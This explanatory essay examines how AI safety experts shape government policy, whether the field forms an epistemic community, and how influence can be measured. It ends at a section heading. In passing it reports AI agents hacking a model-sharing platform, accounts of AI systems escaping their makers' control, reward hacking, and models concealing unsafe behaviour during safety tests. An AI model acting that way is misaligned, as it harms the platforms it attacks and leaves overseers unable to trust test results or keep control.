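# How AI safety experts influence government policy, and whether expertise or official position matters more

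## Experts, official positions and what counts as influence

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. People in the field test AI models for dangerous abilities, research how to keep AI systems under human control and propose rules for the companies that build them. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, appointed advisers on AI and held international summits about its risks. Some of these steps match what AI safety experts had recommended.

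A government may do what an expert recommends for at least three reasons: the expert knew something the government did not, the expert held a post from which to write the policy, or the government already wanted the policy and found an expert useful for defending it. *Studying expert influence* (Christensen, 2022) sets out the sceptics' version of the third explanation, in which politicians use experts as "convenient cover for predetermined political decisions". The reason affects how a research group should try to change AI policy. If knowledge matters most, the group should publish and brief officials. If posts matter most, it should get its people hired. If governments mostly pick experts who already agree with them, neither approach will achieve much.

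### Who the AI safety experts are

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, evaluators, policy analysts and advocates who work on severe harms from advanced AI. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) thought it impossible to define the community precisely, because shared worries hold it together and those worries change. Many members came through effective altruism, a movement that formed at Oxford in the 2010s to work out how to give money away well and later turned to threats to humanity's long-term survival. The community now also includes computer scientists, law professors and employees of AI companies. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) described AI researchers as an "epistemic community", Peter Haas's term for a network of recognised experts who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim.

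Where these people work affects what they can see and what they are free to say. Academics can publish what they like but seldom get to examine a model before its release. Laboratory staff can examine it, but they work for the companies that new rules would bind. Independent evaluators fall between the two groups, and Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the big AI companies can limit evaluators' access or do without them. Think tanks turn research into proposals and are fairly open about wanting to shape policy. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of AI policy research, defines its subject as "the study and shaping" of the norms, laws and institutions that affect AI.

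The AI safety community is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled to 600, while the number of people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. The count is probably low, since one reader pointed out that it left out dozens of organisations.

Philanthropy pays for much of this work. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. Recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey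 Irving, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists the next largest givers for 2026 as Longview Philanthropy ($350 million), the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million) and Macroscopic ($100 million). Its compiler calls many of the figures best guesses, but if they are roughly right, Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the total.

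This concentration matters for judging influence because Christensen's account assumes that experts have some autonomy, meaning that they form their own policy preferences rather than merely mirror somebody else's. He does not require complete independence, since scientists everywhere depend on grants, but he thinks his concept fits advocacy think tanks and hired consultancies badly. A university researcher with a philanthropic grant meets this condition easily enough. The policy staff of an AI company and a think tank with a single donor are harder cases. If such a group secures a policy that its employer or donor wanted, it is hard to tell whether the group's expertise or the funder's money was responsible.

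### Four roles

Titles are a poor guide to what people in or near government can do, so it helps to sort roles by their powers.

An official with power to decide, such as Andrew Ferguson, can bind others, spend public money or enforce a rule. Ferguson is chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a US agency that can investigate and sue AI companies. An official who drafts or tests prepares the text or evidence that someone else uses to decide. Jade Leung did this as chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Both kinds of official hold bureaucratic positions. An appointed adviser has an official mandate to advise but no power to decide. Leung had that role too, as the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. An outsider has no state role. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, was one when he helped investigate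 how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An expert in any of the first three roles is an embedded expert.

One person can hold several roles, and the one with the grander title may carry less power. Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump created in autumn 2026 to coordinate US policy on AI. The Force develops recommendations and must report to the president within 120 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Ferguson can therefore advise as a member of the Force, but he can take part in bringing a case against a company through his role at the Commission.

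Expertise and official position reinforce each other over a career, partly because posts affect what experts know. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that government status probably helped these institutes negotiate access to leading models, because companies that refused would have risked stricter measures. It also argues that this status may have given the institutes access to sensitive information from other agencies. An evaluator who moves into government may therefore become better informed within months.

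### Four levels of success

An expert's efforts can succeed to different degrees. Access is the chance to put a case to someone who can act on it. Attention means that the decision maker takes up the case, for example by asking for options or raising it in a speech. Adoption means that the government writes the recommendation into a law, a budget or an official procedure. Persistence means that the measure still works after the people who produced it have left and the alarm that prompted it has faded.

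In an invented example, Dr Marsh, a university researcher, wants AI companies to report security breaches to the government within three days. She has access if she gets half an hour with the technology minister, even if the minister only thanks her and files the paper. She has attention if the minister repeats her argument in parliament and asks officials to draft something. The bill may still go forward without her clause if the companies object and the finance ministry refuses to pay for an office to receive the reports. If parliament instead passes a ten-day limit and the office opens, she has achieved adoption. But if a new government cuts the office's staff two years later and nobody reads the reports, she has not achieved persistence, even though the law is still on the books.

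In real cases, influence has stopped at each of these levels. Frazier recalls that a letter from industry leaders calling for a moratorium on AI development drew headlines but did nothing to slow the technology. Being right is not enough to move an expert to a higher level either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not prevent them.

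### Influence as a difference

Dr Marsh may reach all four levels and still have had no influence. Suppose the ministry had settled on a ten-day limit before it met her. She had access, the minister quoted her, and the law passed and lasted, but the same law would have passed and lasted without her.

Experts have influence, as the term is used here, when the government makes a different policy from the one it would have made without them. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) follows the political scientist Jack Nagel, who held that an actor has influence when its preferences about a decision help to cause the result. Christensen adapts this idea to experts by requiring that their preferences come from their knowledge.

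A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the counterfactual. Let *g* be the policy that the expert wants, *y* the policy that the government adopts and *y₀* the policy it would have adopted without her. Her influence is the distance by which she brought policy closer to her goal:

influence = |*g* − *y₀*| − |*g* − *y*|

Marsh wants three days and gets ten, so the second term is 7. If the ministry would have chosen ten days anyway, the first term is also 7 and her influence is zero. If it would have chosen thirty, the first term is 27 and her influence is 20 days. If the companies' lobbyists would have raised the limit to sixty days without her, her influence is 50, even though she may feel she lost. And if the limit would have been five days but her campaign stirred up opposition to it, her influence is minus five. The law is the same in all four cases. Researchers can find out *g* and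 *y*, but they can't observe *y₀*, the limit that would have been set without her.

The formula also shows why closeness to the outcome is a bad measure of influence. Dür describes a study that scored countries by how close the final text of the 1992 climate convention came to their wishes. It rated the United States as substantially less influential than the European Union or Japan. He suggests this is because such scores understate the influence of parties with extreme positions, however far those parties moved the result. Keeping a policy unchanged can also count as influence. Christensen includes cases in which experts defend an existing rule against pressure to change it, which are harder to notice because no new law results.

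Separating the influence of knowledge from that of position requires two more counterfactuals: whether the same expert would have changed the policy without the post, and whether someone without the expertise would have made the same change in that post. Events occasionally come close to testing the first. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would give up both her full-time government jobs at the end of September, for personal reasons, and stay on in two advisory ones. She has the same knowledge in October as in September but less formal power. However, ministers who learned to trust her in her old job will presumably still take her calls, so she keeps some of the influence that her position gave her.

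Claims about the AI safety community's influence often ignore what governments would have done without it. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) names the growing number of national AI safety institutes and the recurring summits as successes of the community. These are good examples of adoption, but showing influence would require evidence that governments facing a fast-moving technology would not have founded some such bodies anyway. Timing can also mislead. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after a little-known engineer resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the dangers of AI. But alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control were circulating in the same period and could have prompted both the resignation and the policy changes.

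### Three ways to look for it

The most common method is to trace how a decision was made. Using documents and interviews, a researcher establishes what the experts and other parties initially wanted, whether the experts reached the decision makers, what case they made, how the decision makers responded and how much of the advice remained in the final text. Done well, this lets the researcher check rival explanations one by one. For example, an early draft that already contained the ten-day limit would settle Marsh's case.

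Tracing tends to miss what happened out of sight. Dür warns that researchers can mistake a gap in the record for proof that nothing took place, so he expects the method to underestimate influence. It can also miss cases where officials anticipate what lobbies want. In his example, the European Commission probably adjusts farm proposals to what the farm lobbies will accept before they say anything. Interviews can also mislead, because lobbyists like to claim victories and officials like to claim independence. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) told Dür and a colleague that business had the real influence over European trade policy, while business lobbyists complained about the NGOs' power.

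Documents provide limited evidence of experts' influence. Christensen recommends using plagiarism-detection software to find passages that a government copied from an expert report, and counting how often official documents cite such reports. But officials also copy background material that has no effect on policy, and they sometimes cite a report in order to reject it. Comparing texts also misses advice given by telephone.

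A second approach is to compare countries, or periods, with and without the experts. If governments that employ AI safety experts regulate differently from similar governments that do not, the experts may be the cause. The difficulty is finding governments that are otherwise similar. The US government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press. If British policy follows expert advice more closely, the larger body of experts might explain it, or British ministers might have cared more from the start and paid for more experts as a result. Comparisons over time have a related problem, because governments tend to hire experts when something has gone wrong, and that event would have changed policy anyway.

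Dür describes a before-and-after version by Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz, who studied 15 European Commission legislative proposals in four countries. They measured how far the final national position had moved from the lead ministry's first position towards each interest group. In the formula above, the ministry's first draft stands in for *y₀*. This works only if the draft would have stayed the same without the group. Other lobbies may have moved it, or the ministry may have written the group's wishes into the first version, in which case the measured influence is zero but the real influence is large. A fair comparison also needs groups that did not lobby. *Structural lobbying power* (2026), based on a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, is unusual in including organisations that lobby little or not at all.

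Dür expects process tracing to underestimate influence and measures based on whether groups got what they wanted to overestimate it, so he recommends using both on the same case. He gives no rule for choosing between them when they disagree.

Experiments are the most direct way to test what would have happened without an expert's advice. A researcher might send a briefing on AI risks to a randomly chosen half of several hundred legislators, then compare what the two halves do. Because chance alone decided who received it, a difference too large to be luck must come from the briefing. The experiment can also separate the effect of expertise from that of position, if some legislators get the text under a university letterhead and others get the same text from a government scientist. But it can only measure access and attention, such as whether a legislator opened the message, agreed to a meeting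 or changed a stated opinion. Legislators also talk to each other, so the briefing's contents may reach the half that never received it. Researchers can't randomly assign who becomes the prime minister's adviser or which countries suffer an AI disaster, and few experiments run long enough to find out whether a law survives the next election.

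## What an epistemic community is, and whether AI safety is one

Peter Haas's theory of expert influence applies only to epistemic communities, so how much it can explain about AI policy depends on whether AI safety experts form one.

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" within it. Members can come from different disciplines, need not be natural scientists, and may work in one country or several. They don't have to hold formal meetings, but they do have to share four things.

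Suppose some doctors, chemists and housing inspectors work on lead poisoning in children. They share values that give them a reason to act, since they think a child's health matters more than a landlord's costs. They share causal beliefs about the problem, namely that old paint crumbles into dust, toddlers swallow it, and the lead harms their brains. They use these beliefs to predict the results of policies, such as that stripping the paint would help and handing out vitamins would not. They share tests of validity, which are agreed standards for judging claims, so they would all be convinced by a blood survey of randomly chosen homes but not by a landlord's assurance that his tenants look healthy. And they have a common policy enterprise, which means they direct their professional work at the same set of problems, in this case getting lead out of homes, because they believe people will be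 better off as a result.

The group sets its own tests of validity, and Haas does not claim that these tests lead to the truth. He treats knowledge as belief that the group has come to accept. Such belief may grow more accurate over time but can be mistaken, so the lead specialists could be an epistemic community and still be wrong about lead.

Other scholars had used the term before Peter Haas. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, traces it to the sociologist Burkart Holzner in 1968. Ernst Haas, Peter's father, brought it into the study of international relations to describe groups of scientists. His student John Ruggie widened it in 1975 to people who see the social world in the same way, and thought that holding similar government posts could produce such a shared view. Peter Haas narrowed the term to identifiable people who share the four features.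 Under his definition, a government post can help members spread their ideas, but it doesn't make anyone a member.

### Interest groups, professions and bureaucracies

Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups by whether their members share values, causal beliefs, interests and an agreed body of knowledge. Members of an epistemic community share all four. Members of an interest group or a social movement share values and interests, but not causal beliefs, and they dispute the knowledge or lack it. Members of a profession share causal beliefs and a body of knowledge, but not values or interests. Legislators and government agencies share none of the four, except that agencies in a coalition have common interests.

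In the lead example, a landlords' association is an interest group, and doctors as a whole are a profession. Most doctors accept that lead harms children, but few see housing reform as their concern. In Haas's own example, economists are a profession, and the followers of one school, such as the Keynesians, may form an epistemic community within it. The city's housing department is a bureaucracy, and Haas expects bureaucracies to protect their missions and budgets. If one of the specialists in lead took a job there, he would expect her to keep pursuing her group's aims rather than the department's.

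He also proposes a test to distinguish an epistemic community from an interest group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if they met findings that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would not. Suppose stripping lead paint from houses turned out not to reduce the lead in children's blood. The specialists would stop recommending paint removal, at least until they understood why, while the firms that sell it would keep lobbying for it.

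Experts can pass the test without giving up at the first bad result, because Haas allows for intense arguments inside the group that end in a new consensus. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, takes him to mean that members withhold advice when they face a serious challenge they can't settle by their own standards.

This test is demanding, and Haas's supporting examples fall short of it. They show people who put evidence ahead of an employer or a conviction, but none who left a policy debate because their own theory had failed. In one example, atmospheric scientists stood by their findings even though these hurt the company that employed them. In another, C. Everett Koop, a US Surgeon General who personally opposed abortion, resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

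Two related terms describe groups with no such obligation to withdraw. An advocacy network, a term Cross takes from Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, is a group of activists united by shared ideals. Its members may use research, but their authority does not depend on it. An advocacy coalition, a term from the work of Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, is an alliance that can include experts, interest groups and officials who want the same policy. If the lead specialists allied with a tenants' union, they would form an advocacy coalition with an epistemic community inside it.

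Experts often need such allies. Dunlop describes James Sebenius's argument that experts succeed partly by bargaining, turning a natural coalition of believers into one large enough to win. An observer may then struggle to tell whether the government acted because of the experts' knowledge or the union's votes.

### How Cross and Dunlop changed the question

Cross thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether a group meets Haas's definition of an epistemic community. She argues that these communities can be strong or weak, and that the strong ones are cohesive as well as expert. Cohesion comes from professionalism, which means that members train together, agree on standards, defend the status of their field and come to see themselves as colleagues. She expects a group with strong social ties to persuade governments more easily, because it can settle its disagreements and take a single position.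 She also says that members may be government officials and that their knowledge need not be scientific, so diplomats, for example, could qualify.

Her revision makes the concept fit more groups, but counting officials as members makes it harder to separate the influence of knowledge from that of official position. Cohesion is also a doubtful sign of quality, since a group can agree because the evidence has convinced everyone or because the doubters have left.

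Dunlop objects that Haas lists four features without saying how much each of them matters. We can guess at an order because the withdrawal test depends on causal beliefs and tests of validity, which she thinks Haas treats as non-negotiable. But that doesn't explain why members want the policies they want. If their policy preferences come mostly from their values, the group resembles an advocacy network whose members have doctorates. Dunlop cites a survey by Mitchell and colleagues of nuclear scientists in the United States and Europe, whose policy preferences varied with their country and whether they leaned left or right. The scientists had similar scientific knowledge, so that knowledge can't have been the only source of their advice.

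Dunlop also counted 638 articles, books and chapters that cite Haas's article. She reports that most don't apply the definition carefully and use "epistemic community" as a metaphor for any group of experts who advise on policy. This is a reason for caution when a study describes AI safety as an epistemic community.

### Two studies that apply the label to AI

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that AI safety is an epistemic community. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they did the research, they studied four activities through which the field recruits people and produces knowledge: career advice and online forums, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that the field had formed through the merging of several overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, threats to humanity's survival, and longtermism, the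 view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. They also found that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For instance, a student may find a safety job through a forum and then write papers that the forum's members discuss.

This is good evidence of a shared culture but weaker evidence of how many people belong to it, because the researchers looked where committed members gather. Someone who tests models for a government and never reads the forums would hardly appear. Ahmed and colleagues also use a looser definition than Haas's, requiring shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge but no common policy aim. Their finding that members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations shows that members are in a position to advise, but not that they give the same advice.

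Haydn Belfield had applied the label four years earlier to a larger group. *Activism by the AI Community* covered researchers, engineers, students, campaigners and some other technology workers, and asked when they are likely to persuade governments and companies. Belfield took five conditions from Cross, who had condensed them from other scholars' work. Experts are more likely to succeed when the issue is uncertain and politically prominent; when they have access to decision makers and understand them; when they have respected data and aims that fit existing institutions; when they get involved early or in technical stages of policymaking; and when they are credible and more united than their opponents.

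Belfield judged that all five conditions favoured AI researchers in 2020. They had access to senior people in companies and governments, and in 2015 they had helped set the terms of the debate about safe and beneficial AI. He expected the issue to lose its novelty and become more political, which would leave them with less opportunity for influence, but still some. He was least sure that they met the condition of unity. Other writers doubted that AI researchers agreed about military uses as firmly as the arms control experts behind the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles had agreed about their own subject.

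Belfield's conditions help predict whether a group will persuade anyone, but they don't establish that it is an epistemic community. The people he describes fit Haas's idea of a profession better. They shared technical training, and they campaigned on autonomous weapons, a censored search engine for China, sexual harassment at Google and contracts with US immigration agencies. Belfield also worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was judging the prospects of a community he belonged to.

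### The four features in AI safety

An epistemic community needs recognised expertise as well as the four shared features, and AI safety has an unusual history in this respect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. They escaped some of academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. They probably lost the usual proof of competence that a university post or a journal article gives to outsiders. Governments have since supplied another kind of proof by hiring these people. This complicates Haas's account, in which a reputation for expertise gives people access to officials, because for some AI safety experts an official post has probably helped to create that reputation.

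On values, members agree that people should work to prevent severe harm from AI, but they agree less about which harms belong to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simple idea that a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm that AI systems cause. They argue that this idea conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations talk, partly because many of them have catastrophes in mind. A researcher who studies biased hiring software would count as a member under the simple idea but might not in practice.

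The causal beliefs are more distinctive. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces them to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned their worries into a technical agenda. Its five problems include reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. In this view, harm tends to come from a system that pursues the wrong objective or that people fail to control.

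Members who accept this still disagree about how bad the problem is. Bostrom thinks superintelligent AI could turn out very well or catastrophically, so alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has to come first. Yudkowsky thinks any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and kill everyone. Haas's definition covers beliefs about what policies would achieve as well as what causes a problem, and the two men are far apart on what policies would achieve. If Yudkowsky is right, a rule requiring companies to test their models before release would not prevent the disaster.

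AI safety has more trouble with shared tests of validity. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, whereas alignment researchers have to show that it won't do something, even when a clever user tries to make it. A 99.9% success rate is impressive for a translation program but may mean little for a system whose rare failures could be disastrous.

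In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent test of its central claim, whether a replication, an audit or an attempt to break the system. The sample was small, and Navaie coded it alone. Still, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a test is about 28%, so independent checking is unlikely to be the norm.

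Haas requires only that members share standards, which could be low. But Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for judging safety claims, which would hardly be necessary if the field already agreed on how to judge them. AI safety researchers seem to share a habit of admitting what they don't know, though they don't yet have a common procedure for resolving those uncertainties.

Whether AI safety has a common policy enterprise depends on how broadly one reads the phrase. Haas means common practices directed at a set of problems, and work on those five technical problems fits this well. There is less agreement on legislation. ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory*, a notice for a seminar by the doctoral researcher Matthew Macines, mentions proposals to slow down research on AI capabilities, to speed up alignment research and to regulate in other ways. Macines argues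 that policymakers should assume that the researchers who warn of catastrophe are broadly right, because so much is at stake, but he admits that controversy within the field makes it hard to decide which of their recommendations to follow.

### Company staff, advocates of a halt and AI ethics researchers

Employees of AI companies know a great deal about advanced models and often have a financial stake in them. Belfield cites a newspaper report that, even before the recent boom, specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. Ronald Krebs, one of the critics Cross answers, suspected that members of epistemic communities might be serving their own interests. Cross agrees that policy goals must come from expert knowledge, since experts with another motive lose their authority.

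People who work for a company can still belong to an epistemic community, as Haas's atmospheric scientists show. But their motives are unclear when their advice suits their employer, so advice that would cost the employer money is better evidence of their motives. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a US military project, and two months later Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield links such successes to the shortage of AI specialists, which made it expensive for companies to ignore them. The protest shows that well-paid staff may put their values above the firm's revenue. But few people need expert knowledge to object to weapons work, so the protest is weak evidence of whether the staff would accept the evidence on AI risk whatever it showed.

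Advocates of a halt and advocates of testing are hard to place in the same epistemic community. Both want to prevent catastrophe and may read the same research, but they disagree about what tests can achieve. Advocates of testing believe that evaluators can find a dangerous ability in time for a company or government to act, while advocates of a halt may believe that no available test can show that a very capable system is safe. This is a disagreement about a policy's effects, and Haas expects members to share causal beliefs of that kind.

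Advocates of testing and advocates of a halt could still belong to one community if they agreed on what evidence would settle their dispute. Two specialists in lead poisoning can disagree about whether to strip lead paint or cover it and still belong to one community, provided both accept that the same survey of blood lead levels would settle the question. The AI groups have no obvious equivalent, since a model that passes its tests reassures advocates of testing but not advocates of a halt.

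Researchers who study the present-day harms of AI, such as discrimination and lack of accountability, often work under the name of AI ethics. Many of them reject the idea that loss of control is the central danger. Roytburg and Miller describe these researchers' complaint that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from harms that people, especially in marginalised groups, already suffer. Ethics researchers also tend to explain an AI system's failures by the old inequalities it has absorbed and spread, whereas safety researchers see a badly specified objective. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* takes the criticism further and argues that existential risk is built into the safety community's conception of AI, regardless of what people do with the technology.

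Roytburg and Miller measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and then a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within one group. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%, so much of the contact between the groups depends on a small number of people.

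The two fields are separated in who writes papers together, but people can agree without being coauthors. About half of the authors in this network (51%) had also published work with keywords from both fields. The study counts far more safety researchers than most insiders would. It labels 9,634 authors as working purely on safety, about sixteen times the 600 full-time technical researchers in the 2025 count of the field. Much of the difference comes from people who wrote a single relevant paper. Any claim about how much "AI safety researchers" agree will therefore depend heavily on which of these populations a survey samples.

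In Haas's terms, it makes more sense to treat AI ethics as a separate expert group than as a dissenting wing of AI safety, because it has its own values, explanations and standards of evidence. Dunlop describes Jeremy Youde's study of AIDS policy in South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" disputed the mainstream account of the disease and proposed radically different policies. The comparison is partly unfair to AI ethics, since discrimination by AI systems and loss of control over them can both be real problems. But the effect on a government may be similar. Cross suggests that when expert groups offer conflicting evidence, each will find it harder to succeed.

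### What would make AI safety experts withdraw

A finding that undermined the field's causal beliefs would have to show that advanced AI systems are much easier to control than its members think. The obvious evidence would be a long run of capable models that pass every safety test. But this might not be enough because, as Navaie explains, an advanced model may conceal unsafe behaviour during testing.

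Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and safe models pass her test 99% of the time. If dangerous models pass only 30% of the time, a pass should lower her estimate to about 7%. If they are good at concealment and pass 90% of the time, a pass should lower it only to about 18.5%, so even a perfectly open-minded evaluator would learn almost nothing from the result.

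Navaie goes further and writes that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. That follows only if deceptive models pass more often than safe ones, which could happen if, for example, safe models make clumsy mistakes that a scheming model would avoid. But if members treated passes this way as a general rule, they could count both failed and passed tests as support for the same belief, and no test result could make them withdraw.

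Better tests could get the field out of this position. Researchers could train dangerous tendencies into some models and measure how often inspectors find them without being told which models have them. If inspectors caught nearly all of these and then found nothing in several generations of increasingly capable commercial models, the case for expecting hidden dangers would be much weaker. A pessimist could reply that tendencies which arise by accident are harder to find than planted ones, but would then need to explain what evidence they would accept instead.

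To show that they meet Haas's standard, members could name such a finding in advance and say which recommendation they would drop. It isn't clear that any leading figure has made such a commitment, and the community has no governing body that could make one for all its members. Recent events are a poor guide to how members would respond if they were proved wrong, because the incidents that the 2026 Singapore Consensus describes bore out some of the researchers' warnings.

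It is doubtful that everyone would withdraw, because think tanks and campaign groups have staff to pay and grants to renew, and organisations rarely close because their founding worry has faded. The lack of independent checking that Navaie found also makes withdrawal less likely, since researchers who seldom repeat each other's work will seldom find results that should change their minds. Individuals may find it easier to drop one proposal than to leave the debate. For example, an evaluator who discovered that a test did not predict real behaviour could stop recommending that governments require it, while remaining worried about AI. A record of experts dropping proposals for such reasons would be reasonable evidence that knowledge guides the field's advice.

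### The case for and against the label

The case for calling AI safety an epistemic community rests on its core researchers, who want to prevent the same harms, explain them in similar terms, work on a recognisable list of problems and meet in the same places. Haas never required unanimity, and he expected epistemic communities to be fairly small. By Cross's standards, the researchers have strong social ties, and some already work in government. Their disagreement over a halt might be the kind of internal argument that Haas thought could end in a new consensus.

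However, members of the AI safety field agree most on values and least on what counts as proof and what governments should do. This makes the field closer to an interest group or an advocacy network than to Haas's model. His test requires causal beliefs that evidence can overturn, and the field has not yet agreed on what evidence would overturn its own. Ahmed and colleagues found a real community, but their definition leaves out the policy aim. Belfield's group was too broad to show whether AI safety is an epistemic community.

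The objections apply more strongly to the AI safety community as a whole than to its researchers. As a group, the researchers, evaluators, think tanks, campaigners and company staff look like an advocacy coalition. A smaller group within it, mainly people who study and test advanced models, comes reasonably close to an epistemic community, though its shared tests of validity are weak. Haas's predictions about influence should therefore fit someone who evaluates models for a government better than someone who campaigns for a moratorium, even if the two share the same fears and funder.

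## Why a crisis should give experts influence

An epistemic community can exist for years without changing a single policy. Haas thinks its chance often comes after a shock, an event that makes decision makers doubt their existing understanding and routines. He sums up what follows as uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalization. The argument is easier to test as five premises:

1. A shock shows decision makers that they don't know what the available policies would do.
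2. They look for advice.
3. They turn to an epistemic community to get it.
4. The community's interpretation of the problem changes what they think their own interests are.
5. Members of the community gain posts from which they can preserve the change.

Suppose, in the lead example, doctors discover that lead has poisoned 300 children in one district. The mayor had thought of lead as a problem of old factories, which closed long ago. She doesn't know whether to blame the water, the soil or the paint, so she calls in specialists. They trace the lead to the paint and tell her that leaving it on the walls will cost the city more in special schooling than stripping it would. She starts to see housing repairs as a way to protect her budget rather than as a favour to tenants. She puts one of the specialists in charge of housing inspections, and he adds a paint check to every visit, which is still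 routine when the next mayor takes office.

Haas, following the political scientist Alexander George, uses "uncertainty" to mean that leaders lack adequate information about their situation, or lack the general knowledge to judge where different actions would lead. Leaders faced this kind of uncertainty about how to avoid a nuclear war. The mayor needs an explanation of how lead gets from a wall into a child and what would stop it, not a guess about the landlords' intentions or a table of raw blood readings. Only people with specialised training can give her that explanation.

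A shock matters because institutions seldom reconsider their choices while things seem to be going well. In the 1970s, for example, Norway's oil ministry used the same safety regulations for offshore rigs that it had earlier applied to oil tankers. Haas notes that experts can also produce a shock themselves, without waiting for a disaster, when a discovery reaches the news and alarms both the public and politicians.

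### What experts offer after a shock

Haas lists four services experts can provide. First, they can explain causes and effects and predict the results of different policies, including who would win and who would lose, as they did in the debate over banning the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Second, they can trace the links between problems, so that a government sees how a solution to one problem might do harm in another field, or what will happen if it does nothing. Third, they can help a state, or a faction within it, work out its interests, and fourth, they can help write the policy.

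Working out interests is the most ambitious of these because it can change a leader's aims, which predicting results alone does not do. In the lead example, the specialists gave the mayor a reason to want something she had not wanted before.

Specialists who help write a policy may have much or little influence over it. If the mayor has already decided to strip the paint, they may only settle the details and help her find supporters. If she has not decided, they can narrow her choices by telling her which options won't work. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought that defining the alternatives was the greatest instrument of power.

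Haas also thinks that shocks weaken ordinary power politics, because leaders find it hard to tell who their allies are and which strategy will keep them in office, and because their institutions' standard procedures may stop working. The mayor normally sides with the landlords, who pay for her campaigns. After the poisonings, she can't tell whether voters will blame the landlords or the water company, so she doesn't know whether the landlords' support will help or hurt her.

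Haas doesn't claim that power stops mattering. John Ikenberry, a contributor to his special issue, studied the economists who helped design the economic settlement after the Second World War, and found that experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. Leaders' confusion also fades. Within a few weeks, the landlords' association will probably have a position, a lawyer and a rival study, so it matters a great deal to Haas's argument that experts get posts while leaders are still unsure.

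### Does a shock make leaders doubt themselves?

Leaders may respond to a shock by clinging to what they already believe. Haas himself cites research showing that heads of state who had to make quick decisions about survival in a crisis relied on simplified pictures of reality and strongly resisted changing them. He answers that leaders can get their beliefs from experts, especially when a government regulates a field for the first time and has no firm views about it. This answer is reasonable for a new technology, such as AI when ChatGPT appeared, but weaker for fields in which ministers have had opinions for decades.

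The political scientist David Toke doubts that governments need experts' help in a crisis, since governments may know more than experts about getting through one. Cross, who reports his criticism, accepts that parts of a government may be better at writing policy. But she points out that officials who can draft a law can still use experts' knowledge of the problem.

Cross has her own doubts about the role of crises, because she thinks uncertainty is almost constant in international affairs and one person's crisis may be another's normal. Governments may well call on experts more often after a crisis, but they aren't necessarily more likely to follow the advice. Experts can also succeed without a crisis. Scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused cholera, and when they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, governments were able to adopt international sanitary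 guidelines for the first time. Cholera wasn't new by then, so the scientists' agreement explains the timing better than a shock does.

### Do leaders want advice or an excuse?

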